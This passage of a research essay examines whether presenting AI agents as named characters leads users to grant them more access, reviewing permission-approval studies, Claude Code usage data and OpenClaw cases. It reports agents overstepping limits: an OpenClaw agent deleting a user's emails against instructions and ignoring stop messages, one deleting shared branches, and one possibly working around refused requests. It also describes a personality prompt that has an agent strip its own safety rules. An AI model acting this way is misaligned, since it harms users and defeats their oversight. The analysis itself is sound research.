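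The test would vary both whether the agent is presented as a character and how reliable it is. In a practice stage, half of the people who see each version would watch the agent make 1 mistake in 20 jobs, and the other half would watch it make 6. Everyone would then receive the same 20 requests from the agent, 15 necessary and 5 that ask for more than it needs. The requests would be the same because approval rates wouldn't be comparable if the less reliable agent also made worse requests.

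Participants would also decide which folders the agent can access, whether it may change files or only read them, and how long its access lasts. They would do this before the practice stage and again after it. The first round would show how the character affects users who know little else about the agent, and the second would show whether they adjust their standing permissions based on what they've seen. The researchers should also record who opens the details of an action before approving it, and leave questions about trust until the end, since asking earlier could make participants more cautious.

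The main outcome is *F*, the approval rate for overreaching actions, with *F*₀ for the plain agent and *F*₁ for the character. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*F*₀(1 − *F*₀) + *F*₁(1 − *F*₁)] / (*F*₁ − *F*₀)²

people if each makes one such decision. For a rise from 40% to 50%, this gives 384, and a slightly stricter version of the formula gives 388, so about 390 is a sensible target. If a study of that size found no difference at all, it would rule out effects of more than about 7 points in either direction. Detecting a rise of only 5 points would take about 1,530 people per group.

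Each participant in this design judges five overreaching actions, which reduces the number of people needed, but not to a fifth. Someone who approves one bad request is more likely to approve the next. With *k* decisions per person and a correlation *ρ* between them, the number of people needed is

*n* × [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] / *k*.

If *ρ* is 0.3, which is a guess, five decisions each bring the 390 down to about 170 per group.

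Testing whether a character makes people less responsive to an agent's poor record takes a larger sample. Suppose that users of the plain agent approve 40% of overreaching actions when its record is good and 25% when it is poor, while users of the character approve 50% and 45%. Approval then falls by 15 points with the plain agent but by only 5 with the character. Detecting that 10-point difference would take about 730 people in each of the four groups if each person made one decision, or about 320 per group (roughly 1,280 in total) if each made five.

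Approval of needed actions matters too, and users' net earnings reflect both kinds of approval. If users of the plain agent approve 95% of needed actions and 40% of overreaching ones, they gain 2.85 euros and lose 2 on average, for a net gain of 85 cents. If users of the character approve 98% and 50%, they gain 2.94 euros and lose 2.50, for a net gain of 44 cents. The character would then have cost each user an average of 41 cents, even though it led them to approve more of the needed actions.

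Two extra groups would bring the test closer to real products. In one, people would name the agent themselves, as users of dots and OpenClaw do. In the other, the agent would have no name or face, only a job title such as "chief of staff", which would separate the effect of a claimed role from that of a personality. Some participants should also keep the agent for several weeks, since the effect of a character may change with time. Even then, people might be more careful on their own computers than the experiment suggests, because losing a euro is much less painful than losing family photographs.

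## Experiments on approving an agent's actions

Until someone runs that test, the best guide to a character's possible effect is how much permission decisions vary when the character stays the same. In each of several recent experiments, all participants dealt with the same agent, presented in the same way, while researchers varied the requests or how they were made. Older research on phone permissions shows what happens when requests are repeated.

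### Three ways to supervise the same day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent sorted an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and then finished the travel plans. It proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Of these, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking the requested ride for $35, and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had mentioned.

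Each participant used one of three permission designs:

- With action-by-action approval (34 people), the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automatic review (44 people), a model had decided beforehand which actions to let through. It allowed 8 necessary ones and passed the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the participant.
- With standing rules (35 people), the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

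People with standing rules blocked 40% of overreach, compared with 54% under automatic review and 60% under action-by-action approval. After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those using action-by-action approval (±12 points), which means they let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automatic review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead under every design.

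Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, which could have biased the result. But among the 94 people who were randomly assigned, the gap between standing rules and action-by-action approval was 25 points. That figure is rough because only 16 of them had standing rules, but the late recruits evidently did not create the difference.

The rules allowed few overreaching actions automatically. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules produced 199 requests, of which participants approved 133. The agent therefore carried out 148 overreaching actions, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

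The table gives the share of people who approved each overreaching action when the agent asked.

| Overreaching action | Action by action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
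| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The last column overstates the effect of the rules, because people who had chosen "never" for a category no longer received requests in it, and they were probably the most reluctant to approve. But the comparison of overreach blocked includes everyone and every action, and it still shows a gap of 20 points. People with rules took about nine seconds per request, compared with about eight for people who approved every action, so they were not simply clicking faster. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons. Perhaps writing a rule feels like dealing with the risk, so the later request seems like a formality.

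Participants often approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, they answered questions about what such an assistant should be allowed to do. People in the standing-rules group later received 56 requests for actions they had answered "never" to, and they approved 24. They felt about as much in control as people in the other two groups, who blocked more overreach. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly reports, from a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, that users often didn't notice lapses in oversight.

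The type of action affected approval more than the permission design did. When people approved each action individually, approval rates for the airport call and the public post differed by 68 percentage points, although the same assistant proposed both. Most of that gap comes from the call, which costs nothing and might help a traveller. Approving the call is arguably sensible, so it counts as overreach but not as an excess permission. Excluding the call, people who approved action by action said yes to 32% of overreaching requests, and people with standing rules said yes to 61%.

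When asked to approve actions one at a time, people approved 94% of necessary actions and 40% of overreaching ones. They could tell the two kinds apart fairly well (sensitivity *d*′ = 1.81) but leaned toward approving (criterion *c* = −0.66). Both values are very close to the invented figures used earlier for users of a plain agent.

Yan's agent was not entirely plain, however, because the instructions described the participant's job as "like supervising a new assistant". Giving the agent a junior role might make people watchful or indulgent, but we can't tell from the experiment which it did, because everyone read the same description. The experiment was also a simulation lasting about 11 minutes, in which nobody could lose money or files.

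### An email that nobody checked

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech used a working agent, OpenClaw. They gave it five tasks on a study computer with invented documents and a test email account. All had used chatbots, but none had used OpenClaw or anything like it. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on measures including how well it had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

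| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

For email, the students' wish to be asked first was about two points higher than for the other tasks, while their trust in the agent was less than one point lower. They evidently wanted a say before the agent wrote to a professor even without distrusting it very much.

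Pochampally and colleagues call the students' main complaint "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the email task. One acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a review. The students objected to the lack of a runtime approval. Sending the email was not overreach in the sense used here, because the task was to write and send it. The scheduling task produced a better example of overreach, because the agent also saved a file that nobody had asked for. Eight students said they were surprised to find it.

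It is less certain that the students regretted the email despite a good result. Email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the distrust may have come from the message itself. Or the students may have rated the result lower because they disliked how the agent sent it. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the study asked only one question about each attitude. All the students also did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, straight after an easy search. They used a version of OpenClaw that sent messages without showing a draft, so the ratings partly reflect that design. Twenty students from one department are enough to show that email differed from most of the other tasks, but not to estimate how large the difference would be for other people.

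Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, not just when the stakes are high. They base this on the submission check, which had the highest stakes but was the task where people least wanted to be asked for approval. But in that task the agent only named a file, and the student still had to submit it, so the comparison is as much between advice and action as between low and high stakes. They also acknowledge that their tasks can't separate the effects of reversibility and visibility.

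*DelegationBench* (2026) does separate them. It tests whether AI models ask for approval when they should, using pairs of scenarios that differ in one respect, such as whether the agent moves a file to the Trash or deletes it permanently. Three computer science students labelled its 156 scenarios, and the majority thought the agent should act in 69 and ask for approval in 71. Three people's labels are useful for testing a model but are weak evidence about users in general.

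Yan's results only partly support either explanation. Under action-by-action approval, 12 of 34 people agreed to the permanent deletion, the same number as for the travel insurance and for reading bank transactions. People were not visibly deterred by the deletion being irreversible, though they may not have minded losing an old timesheet. With so few people, the true approval rate for any of these actions could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 50%. The public post was the least popular request under all three designs, as one would expect if visibility matters. But the airport call also reached outsiders, and nearly everyone approved it. People may care more about what others learn about them than about whether the agent contacts others.

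The two experiments also show that people who want an agent to ask permission don't always refuse when it overreaches. The students wanted OpenClaw to ask before it sent anything. Yan's participants chose "ask" for four rules out of five, but when the agent did ask, they approved two thirds of the overreach.

### Data that seems necessary

An agent can also ask for information, and users may not know whether the agent needs it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant. For tasks such as booking a flight, participants decided which data the assistant could share with which tool. They could allow or refuse each request, either once or permanently. A quarter of the requests included data that the task did not require.

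Participants' decisions depended heavily on the subject of the task. They chose "always share" in 56% of decisions about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. Decisions also varied within a subject. For travel, participants chose "always share" for the calendar 44% of the time but for a cloud drive only 18% of the time, because the drive held documents such as passport scans. So a user who grants "access for travel" in one step may be combining permissions they would have judged differently one at a time.

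Participants shared unnecessary data more often than they withheld necessary data. Before deciding on permissions, they had picked out the data they thought each task required, so Wu and colleagues could compare those choices with the data each task actually required.

| Data | Participant thought it necessary | Participant thought it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Shared 89% of the time | Shared 67% of the time |
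| Unnecessary | Shared 78% of the time | Shared 38% of the time |

Participants allowed access to unnecessary data that seemed necessary more often than to necessary data that seemed unnecessary. This resembles the result at the Harvard dormitories, where people let a robot in when it had a plausible errand. It also suggests that a character could increase an agent's access without making users like or trust it more. If users think a "chief of staff" needs to see more than a "file agent" does, they will share more with it, though nobody has tested this.

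The study's design should have made these participants unusually careful. The researchers first asked them about their privacy concerns, which tends to make people more cautious, and every permission question came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might request too much. But the data were imaginary, so oversharing had no consequences. Some of the oversharing would also have been harmless in real life. People shared the name of a workspace in 89% of the cases where the task did not require it, but they withheld their social security number almost half the time even when the task required it. Wu counts sharing as excessive whenever the task does not require the data, which is a stricter standard than whether the expected harm exceeds the benefit.

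### Credit from an earlier task

The students at Virginia Tech judged the same agent differently from task to task. This seems to conflict with an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which people's beliefs about a simulated AI carried over between unrelated tasks. The AI answered 30% of the grammar questions correctly, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the questions about images, and the order of the tasks varied between participants.

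People carried their impression of the AI from one task to the next. Once the researchers controlled for what people believed at the end of one task, the AI's actual accuracy in that task made no further difference to what people expected in the next.

Both findings can be true. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that users carry over their opinion of an agent's competence, but whether they want to approve an action depends on the action. The students may have thought OpenClaw was equally clever throughout and still wanted to read the email.

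Users also differ in how accurate they expect the same agent to be before it has done anything. Biswas and colleagues measured people's general readiness to trust automation on a five-point scale. Each additional point on that scale was associated with an initial estimate of the AI's accuracy about 8 points higher.

### From phone permissions to approval fatigue

Researchers documented careless permission decisions long before personal agents existed. In 2012, Android phones listed everything an app wanted to access before the user installed it, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In each study, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know the permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly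 answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

Most survey respondents claimed that they had at least once decided against an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could describe such an occasion in detail. This is another reason to record permission decisions instead of asking people about them afterwards. The apps had names and icons but were not presented as characters, so inattention and poor understanding can lead people to grant a lot of access without thinking about it, even when no character is involved.

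Phones now mostly ask for permission when an app first needs something. This makes each request more specific but increases the number of requests, and people respond less to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured this over three weeks in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They had 102 students download, install and rank three apps every weekday on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on these four permissions and knew they could lose course credit if they made too many dangerous choices.

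At first, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. Three weeks later, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%. Attention partly recovered after a day without warnings, but not enough to prevent the decline.

Some of the decline may reflect learning, since students who had installed several risky apps without harm had some reason to relax. But that was equally true for the students who saw the changing warnings, and their rejection rate fell by 11 points, compared with 32 for those who saw the unchanging ones. So about two thirds of the decline with the unchanging warnings seems to come from their sameness. Vance and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment in which people saw a series of identical messages in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when the text changed. The dialogue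 for approving an agent's command likewise looks the same whether the command lists a folder or deletes it.

Yan's results don't rule out fatigue. The people who received the most requests approved the least overreach, but 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. Vance's statistical model implies that a typical student would reject 89% of risky apps at the start, 83% after 18 identical warnings and 54% after 71, the average number students saw. A fall of 6 points would be hard to detect in a group of 34. Yan's participants had no days of rest between requests, so they may have tired faster than Vance's students, but the experiment was not designed to measure fatigue.

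A busy agent could produce 71 requests in a morning. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) mentions users who switch off approval to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. There is still little experimental evidence on how that many requests affect people who supervise agents. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer, with no human participants, to calculate that a safeguard that refers more actions to the reviewer can be less safe than one that refers fewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit or the need to keep working.

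More frequent questions can also help users, however. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps shortened the task by about 14%, and about 81% of participants preferred working this way. A request can save the user work if it catches a mistake early, but repeated requests to approve harmless commands only teach the user to approve without thinking.

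### How much is left for a character to explain

People give agents and apps too much permission even when nobody has tried to make the software more appealing. Repetition is the cause with the best experimental support, because Vance and colleagues randomly varied how the warnings looked and recorded what people installed. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Yan's participants approved about a third of the less innocent overreach in a short session. Apparent need may explain some of those approvals, since a lounge pass and travel insurance are both plausible things for an agent to request for a day of travel.

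The type of action clearly affects what people allow, but that doesn't mean they allow too much. Someone who approves the airport call and rejects the public post is using their judgement. People allow too much when they misread the type of action, for example by mistaking a permanent deletion for routine tidying. Considering whether an action can be undone should protect them from the worst mistakes, but the evidence that they consider this is mixed.

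None of these experiments varied the agent's character, so they don't show that its effect is small, but they do give a sense of scale. If a character raised approval of overreach by 10 percentage points, the average user would approve 0.7 more of the 7 overreaching actions in Yan's day, half of the 1.4 by which standing rules fell short of action-by-action approval. The increase would probably come from requests such as the lounge pass, which about a third of people approved, because approval of the airport call could hardly rise further.

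Fatigue could weaken or strengthen the effect. A user who has stopped reading the requests may barely notice which agent is making them, so the character would matter less as the weeks go by. Or the user may stop judging each action and rely on a general impression of the agent, which would make the character matter more.

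## What users of deployed agents do and report

In those experiments, people supervised an agent only briefly, and mostly with files, money and inboxes that weren't their own. Evidence from deployed agents avoids both problems, but nobody assigned the users to a particular agent, name or set of permissions, so a link between an agent's character and its access could have several causes.

### What Claude Code users approve

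Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs shell commands, often from a plain text window. It has a human first name and says "I", but users don't name it or write a personality for it during set-up. Its usage logs therefore give some idea of how much people let an agent do when its maker does little to present it as a character.

For most of its history, Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the rise may not reflect a change in behaviour.

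A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users permit too much. A programmer who asks for a bug fix will mostly see commands that the fix requires. If 99 of every 100 requests deserve approval, someone who approves 97 is refusing at least two useful ones. Irreversible actions also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models appeared impossible to undo. However, a model classified the actions, and it couldn't see everything those companies' systems did.

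To find out whether people would also approve a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, perhaps partly because people who rush through requests reach the fiftieth sooner.

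If the testers approved harmless commands 97% of the time, as users do, their sensitivity (*d*′) was about 0.78 and their criterion (*c*) about −1.49. Yan's participants scored 1.81 and −0.66 when they approved actions one at a time, so they were much better at telling harmful from harmless requests and less inclined to approve them. This comparison is rough, because the 97% comes from a different group of people and the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with automatic review. Still, the testers refused just one in seven harmful commands, so the estimates could be off by a lot without changing the conclusion.

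Agents also cause harm in real sessions. Anthropic's internal record of incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Among sessions that the company's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Flagged sessions are unusual, so this isn't the rate in ordinary use, and some of the actions may have gone ahead under a standing rule, without a request for approval.

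As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed every command, and many more allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Altogether, 62% of users had at some time either switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

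A character could raise the 97% approval rate by three percentage points at most. It could increase standing permission by much more, because only a quarter of sessions begin with permission requests switched off. An experiment that counted only runtime approvals might therefore miss most of the effect.

Users also respond differently to different kinds of request from the same agent. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People may read plans more carefully than commands, but rejecting a plan is also a way to improve it, whereas rejecting a command delays work the user has already asked for.

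### More experience, more access

People who have used Claude Code for longer tend to supervise it less closely. In Anthropic's analysis from February 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them without any manual approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, but the logs only measure reliance. Users could instead have grown tired of approving actions, or discovered a setting they had wanted all along.

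Self-selection may also explain part of the curve. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. The curve therefore compares beginners of every kind with heavy users, who may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that they still pay attention, but now intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. That is plausible, so logs of users granting more standing permission don't necessarily mean that they have stopped supervising. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by the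 agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Interrupting works well when the agent is going in the wrong direction, but it is much less useful against a deletion, which may finish before the user can react.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees seem to have relied on it more as it became more reliable, which is roughly what would happen if their trust were calibrated. Outside the company, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released better models, so improvements in the models probably weren't the only cause.

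The agent was called Claude throughout, so giving it a name can't be what made users more permissive over those months. The logs don't rule out a slower influence, such as users growing fond of Claude. They also don't cover a plain, unnamed version of the agent, so they can't show whether people would give it the same freedom.

### The reasons practitioners give

Logs don't record why people grant permission. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* between June and August 2026, then used their answers to write a survey that 115 others completed. Most of the interviewees used Claude Code. The table shows answers from the 107 survey respondents who continued to the permissions questions.

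| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| More likely to allow read-only access | 98% |
| More likely to allow access in a controlled or isolated environment | 82% |
| More likely to allow access with clear limits | 81% |
| More likely to allow access if experience or reputation has made them trust the tool or its vendor | 57% |
| Less likely to allow the agent to delete files | 69% |
| Less likely to allow a request that doesn't fit the task | 67% |
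| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Would never allow access to email or other personal information | 59% |
| Would never allow administrator-level commands | 56% |

These are mostly good reasons. Limits and isolation reduce what the user can lose, and a request that doesn't fit the task is a fair sign of overreach. Trust comes well below them. One interviewee trusted the tool but didn't assume it did what it claimed.

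People say they would set stricter limits on agents than Claude Code's users actually set. In the survey, 23% would never let an agent delete a file, but a rule that permits any shell command also permits deletion. The two groups are different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke their own rule. It fits the survey's other answers, though, in which only 48% said they read permission requests carefully and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar.

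More than half of these practitioners would also refuse an agent access to their email, which is one of the first things users of a personal agent connect. But they were thinking of coding agents, which rarely need email. Someone who would refuse it to a coding agent might still give it to Puck, either because Puck is a character or simply because managing email is Puck's job.

The reasons don't include the agent's name or personality. This is only weak evidence that they don't matter, because the survey's options came from the interviews, whose questions weren't about personality, and coding agents have little personality to remark on. Users may also apply social rules to computers without realising it, as Reeves and Nass proposed, in which case they wouldn't list those rules as reasons.

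The interviews show how easily an agent can do too much with access that seemed reasonable. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several of an agent's requests during a debugging session. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found a legitimate alternative or a way around the refusals.

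### What OpenClaw users write about

OpenClaw users choose the agent's name and personality during setup, so they have more reason to mention them. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own use of OpenClaw between late January and late April 2026. A language model labelled each one with the main value at stake, the part of the agent concerned, and whether the value was met.

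The most common values in the posts were autonomy (20%), dependability (20%) and affordability (14%). Autonomy here means the user's ability to pursue their own goals. The aspects of the agent people discussed most were the underlying model and running costs. About 8% of posts, or roughly 6,000, were about access to files, accounts and other resources.

Persona shared a category with the system prompt and the agent's role. That category ranked seventeenth of eighteen, below planning, which had 493 posts, so it made up at most 0.7% of the total. People wrote about access at least twelve times as often as they wrote about anything in that category.

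The count understates how often personality came up, because each post received only one label for the part of the agent it concerned. A post about giving Samantha an email password because she was so charming would probably have been labeled access. The list of values also had no obvious place for affection or companionship. Ma and colleagues based it partly on an established list of thirteen values, but left out courtesy because it concerns politeness between people. That was sensible for their purposes, but social treatment of an agent was most likely to show up under courtesy. The model assigned values that weren't on the list to about 700 posts, which the analysis excluded. Even if all of those posts concerned personality, it would remain a minor subject.

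Ma and colleagues also read 240 excerpts closely and found that some users kept giving their agents more access. One was arranging to give an agent a phone number and access to a debit card. Others had set limits beforehand, for example by running OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from their own files. Users who wrote about risk usually described access they had granted, not harm they had suffered.

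Permission requests annoyed some of these users, especially when they thought they had already authorised the action. One asked how to stop a Mac Mini from repeatedly asking permission to do what it had been told to do. Such irritation can lead users to grant an agent broad standing permission even though they trust it no more than before.

The posts can't show how many users widened their agents' access, since one enthusiast may have written dozens of them. They also come from people who chose to post publicly during OpenClaw's first months, when its users were early adopters.

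A survey of 436 people who had used OpenClaw found that they cared about similar things (Du, 2026, *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*). Users had a more favourable attitude to the agent if they saw more advantage in it over other tools, thought it more intelligent or found it better tailored to their needs, and those with a more favourable attitude were more likely to intend to keep using it. Advantage over other tools had the strongest association with attitude (a standardised coefficient of 0.32, against 0.27 for intelligence and 0.21 for personalisation).

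Personalisation in this survey means that the agent adapts its service to the user's preferences. Du didn't ask about the agent's name, its personality or the access people had given it. The survey is more useful on trust, since many respondents evidently meant to keep using an agent they had doubts about. On a five-point scale, they averaged 3.90 for intention to continue and 2.94 for distrust, which is close to the midpoint. The correlation between the risk they saw and their intention to continue was only −0.29. But Du surveyed only people who had already tried OpenClaw, so the figures leave out anyone whose doubts had kept them from trying it.

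### Puck and Kicker

Two journalists who tried dots at their launch described agents with unmistakable characters. Voorhees used Puck more and more over the following days. He wrote that its requests for access "felt natural" and let him get comfortable with expanding what it could do.

This account comes closer than any other field evidence to showing the suspected effect, because a user grants a named creature more and more access and feels at ease about it. But Voorhees praises the pacing of Puck's requests. Each came when he could see what it was for, and none felt like an annoying interruption. A plain agent could time its requests the same way. His account also doesn't suggest that he gave Puck too much access. A request tied to a current task is easier to judge than a list of permissions at installation, so good pacing may have helped him decide well.

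His main complaint about access was that he couldn't extend Puck's easily enough. Puck could work on only one Mac at a time, so before it could update a script on another machine, he had to connect to that machine and authorise Puck from there. A company that acted on such complaints would remove a step that now limits how much one approval can expose.

Casey Newton, the founder of the technology publication Platformer, had a dot called Kicker, which looked like a pillowy blue cloud. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of Newton's report, Kicker declined an invitation that clashed with Newton's schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and helped complete an insurance form by finding a lease and checking budget documents. It also emailed his speaking agent, with his permission. Newton estimated that Kicker did about two hours of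 work and took 15 minutes of his time.

Those tasks required access to a calendar, correspondence and financial records, which is a lot to give an agent within days of its release. Newton's reasons seem to have been practical. He considered both the benefits and the risks to privacy and security real. The summary describes using an agent as trusting the platform, meaning the company behind the agent, and doesn't mention trusting Kicker. It also quotes the analyst Benedict Evans, who complained of "childish anthropomorphism" in OpenAI's launch video. A cute design evidently puts some people off, and they may grant the agent less access or never try it.

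Both men were also journalists reviewing the product. Unlike ordinary users, they had a reason to grant it access just to have much to write about. OpenAI doesn't offer a dot without a name and a face, so neither man could try one for comparison.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta. Yue described the incident on the social network X. Yue had told the agent to look through an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing without approval. It began deleting emails anyway and continued after Yue messaged it from a phone to stop. Yue had to run to the Mac Mini that hosted the agent to shut it down.

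Yue explained that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and its contents filled the model's context. The software then replaced older text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction, and the instruction to wait for approval was lost.

By this account, Yue trusted the agent because of its record. That is a better basis for trust than a pleasant manner, but the record was weaker evidence than it seemed. If the agent had sorted the test inbox once a day for three weeks without a mistake, those 21 successes would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 13%. They would also provide almost no evidence about a failure that occurs only when an inbox is too large for the context, because the test inbox was too small to trigger it. The possible loss was also greater in the real inbox, so both *p* and *L* rose when Yue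 switched to it.

The case also shows the difference between an instruction and a control. OpenClaw had the system privileges to delete mail the whole time. Only an instruction in its context made it ask first, and that instruction was no longer there when it deleted the mail.

Yue doesn't mention the agent's name or personality when explaining the decision, and earlier success on a safer task is enough to account for it. Yue might not have noticed any influence from the agent's character, though. People who tell a colleague to wait for approval can expect the colleague to remember, and an agent that replies like a colleague may encourage the same expectation. But an agent with no name that accepts instructions in ordinary English and answers "understood" would encourage it too. Yue is an alignment expert and presumably knew more than most users about how agents fail, so knowing about the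 risk in general was not enough protection.

### Who gives an agent a character

Even if OpenClaw users with rich personality files were found to grant more access, the files might not be the cause. Suppose that, of 100 users, 40 are enthusiasts who grant 8 of every 10 requests and 60 are cautious people who grant 4, and that having a personality file doesn't change what either group does. Enthusiasts enjoy writing these files, so 30 of them have one, compared with 15 of the cautious users. The 45 people with a file then grant an average of 6.7 requests in 10, and the 55 without one grant 4.7, only because enthusiasts were more likely to write one.

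Comparing users who report similar enthusiasm would help, but only as far as the questions capture what makes people both playful and permissive. Length of use is a further difficulty, because someone who has used an agent for six months has had more occasions to connect accounts and to add to its personality, and OpenClaw's agents can add to the personality file themselves. Access may also lead users to give an agent a character. An agent that reads its user's email can refer to the user's friends and plans, which could make it seem more like a person and prompt the user to name it.

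Differences between products also reflect their designers' choices. If dot users granted more access than users of a plainer agent, the cause could be dot's presentation as a creature, its gradual requests or a justified belief that the cloud computer limits the damage. In the last case, the extra access might not be excessive.

Self-selection could also hide a real effect. Technically skilled users may see no point in a personality file, and they are also the most able to isolate an agent on a spare machine and give it nearly unlimited permissions there. Even if a character led less experienced users to open more of their folders, a comparison of agents with and without characters might find no difference, or find that the plain agents had more access.

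## Ways of presenting the agent and controlling its access

Companies have to choose how to present their agents, though no one has yet measured how presenting an agent as a character affects its access. They also have to choose what the software lets the agent do, and this choice is largely independent of the first. For example, a company can restrict an agent presented as a plush creature to one folder, or give an agent with no name access to a whole disk.

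### A full character

OpenClaw's template bluntly justifies giving an agent a character by saying that an agent without a personality is "just a search engine with extra steps". OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* suggests a better reason, because it favours agents that point out bad ideas early. For example, an agent that objects to deleting the only copy of a file is more useful than one that agrees to do it.

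The same guide includes a prompt that has the agent rewrite its own personality file, and parts of the prompt work against safety. It tells the agent to stop hedging, although expressions of doubt help people catch an AI's mistakes. It also tells the agent to delete any rule that could appear in "an employee handbook", a description that fits "Ask before deleting anything". Users who keep such rules in AGENTS.md, as the guide recommends, should be unaffected, but users who put them in SOUL.md could lose them.

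OpenAI's reasons are more practical. *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company wanted dots to look approachable without getting in the way of work. Names and distinct looks help people tell agents apart when several share a workspace, and animation shows when an agent is working. These features help users supervise agents, but coloured labels and a progress bar would work equally well. Users can start a dot without choosing a character or a name. They can also style it as an "O", though *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy* (Siegler, 2026) describes even the "O" as somehow cute.

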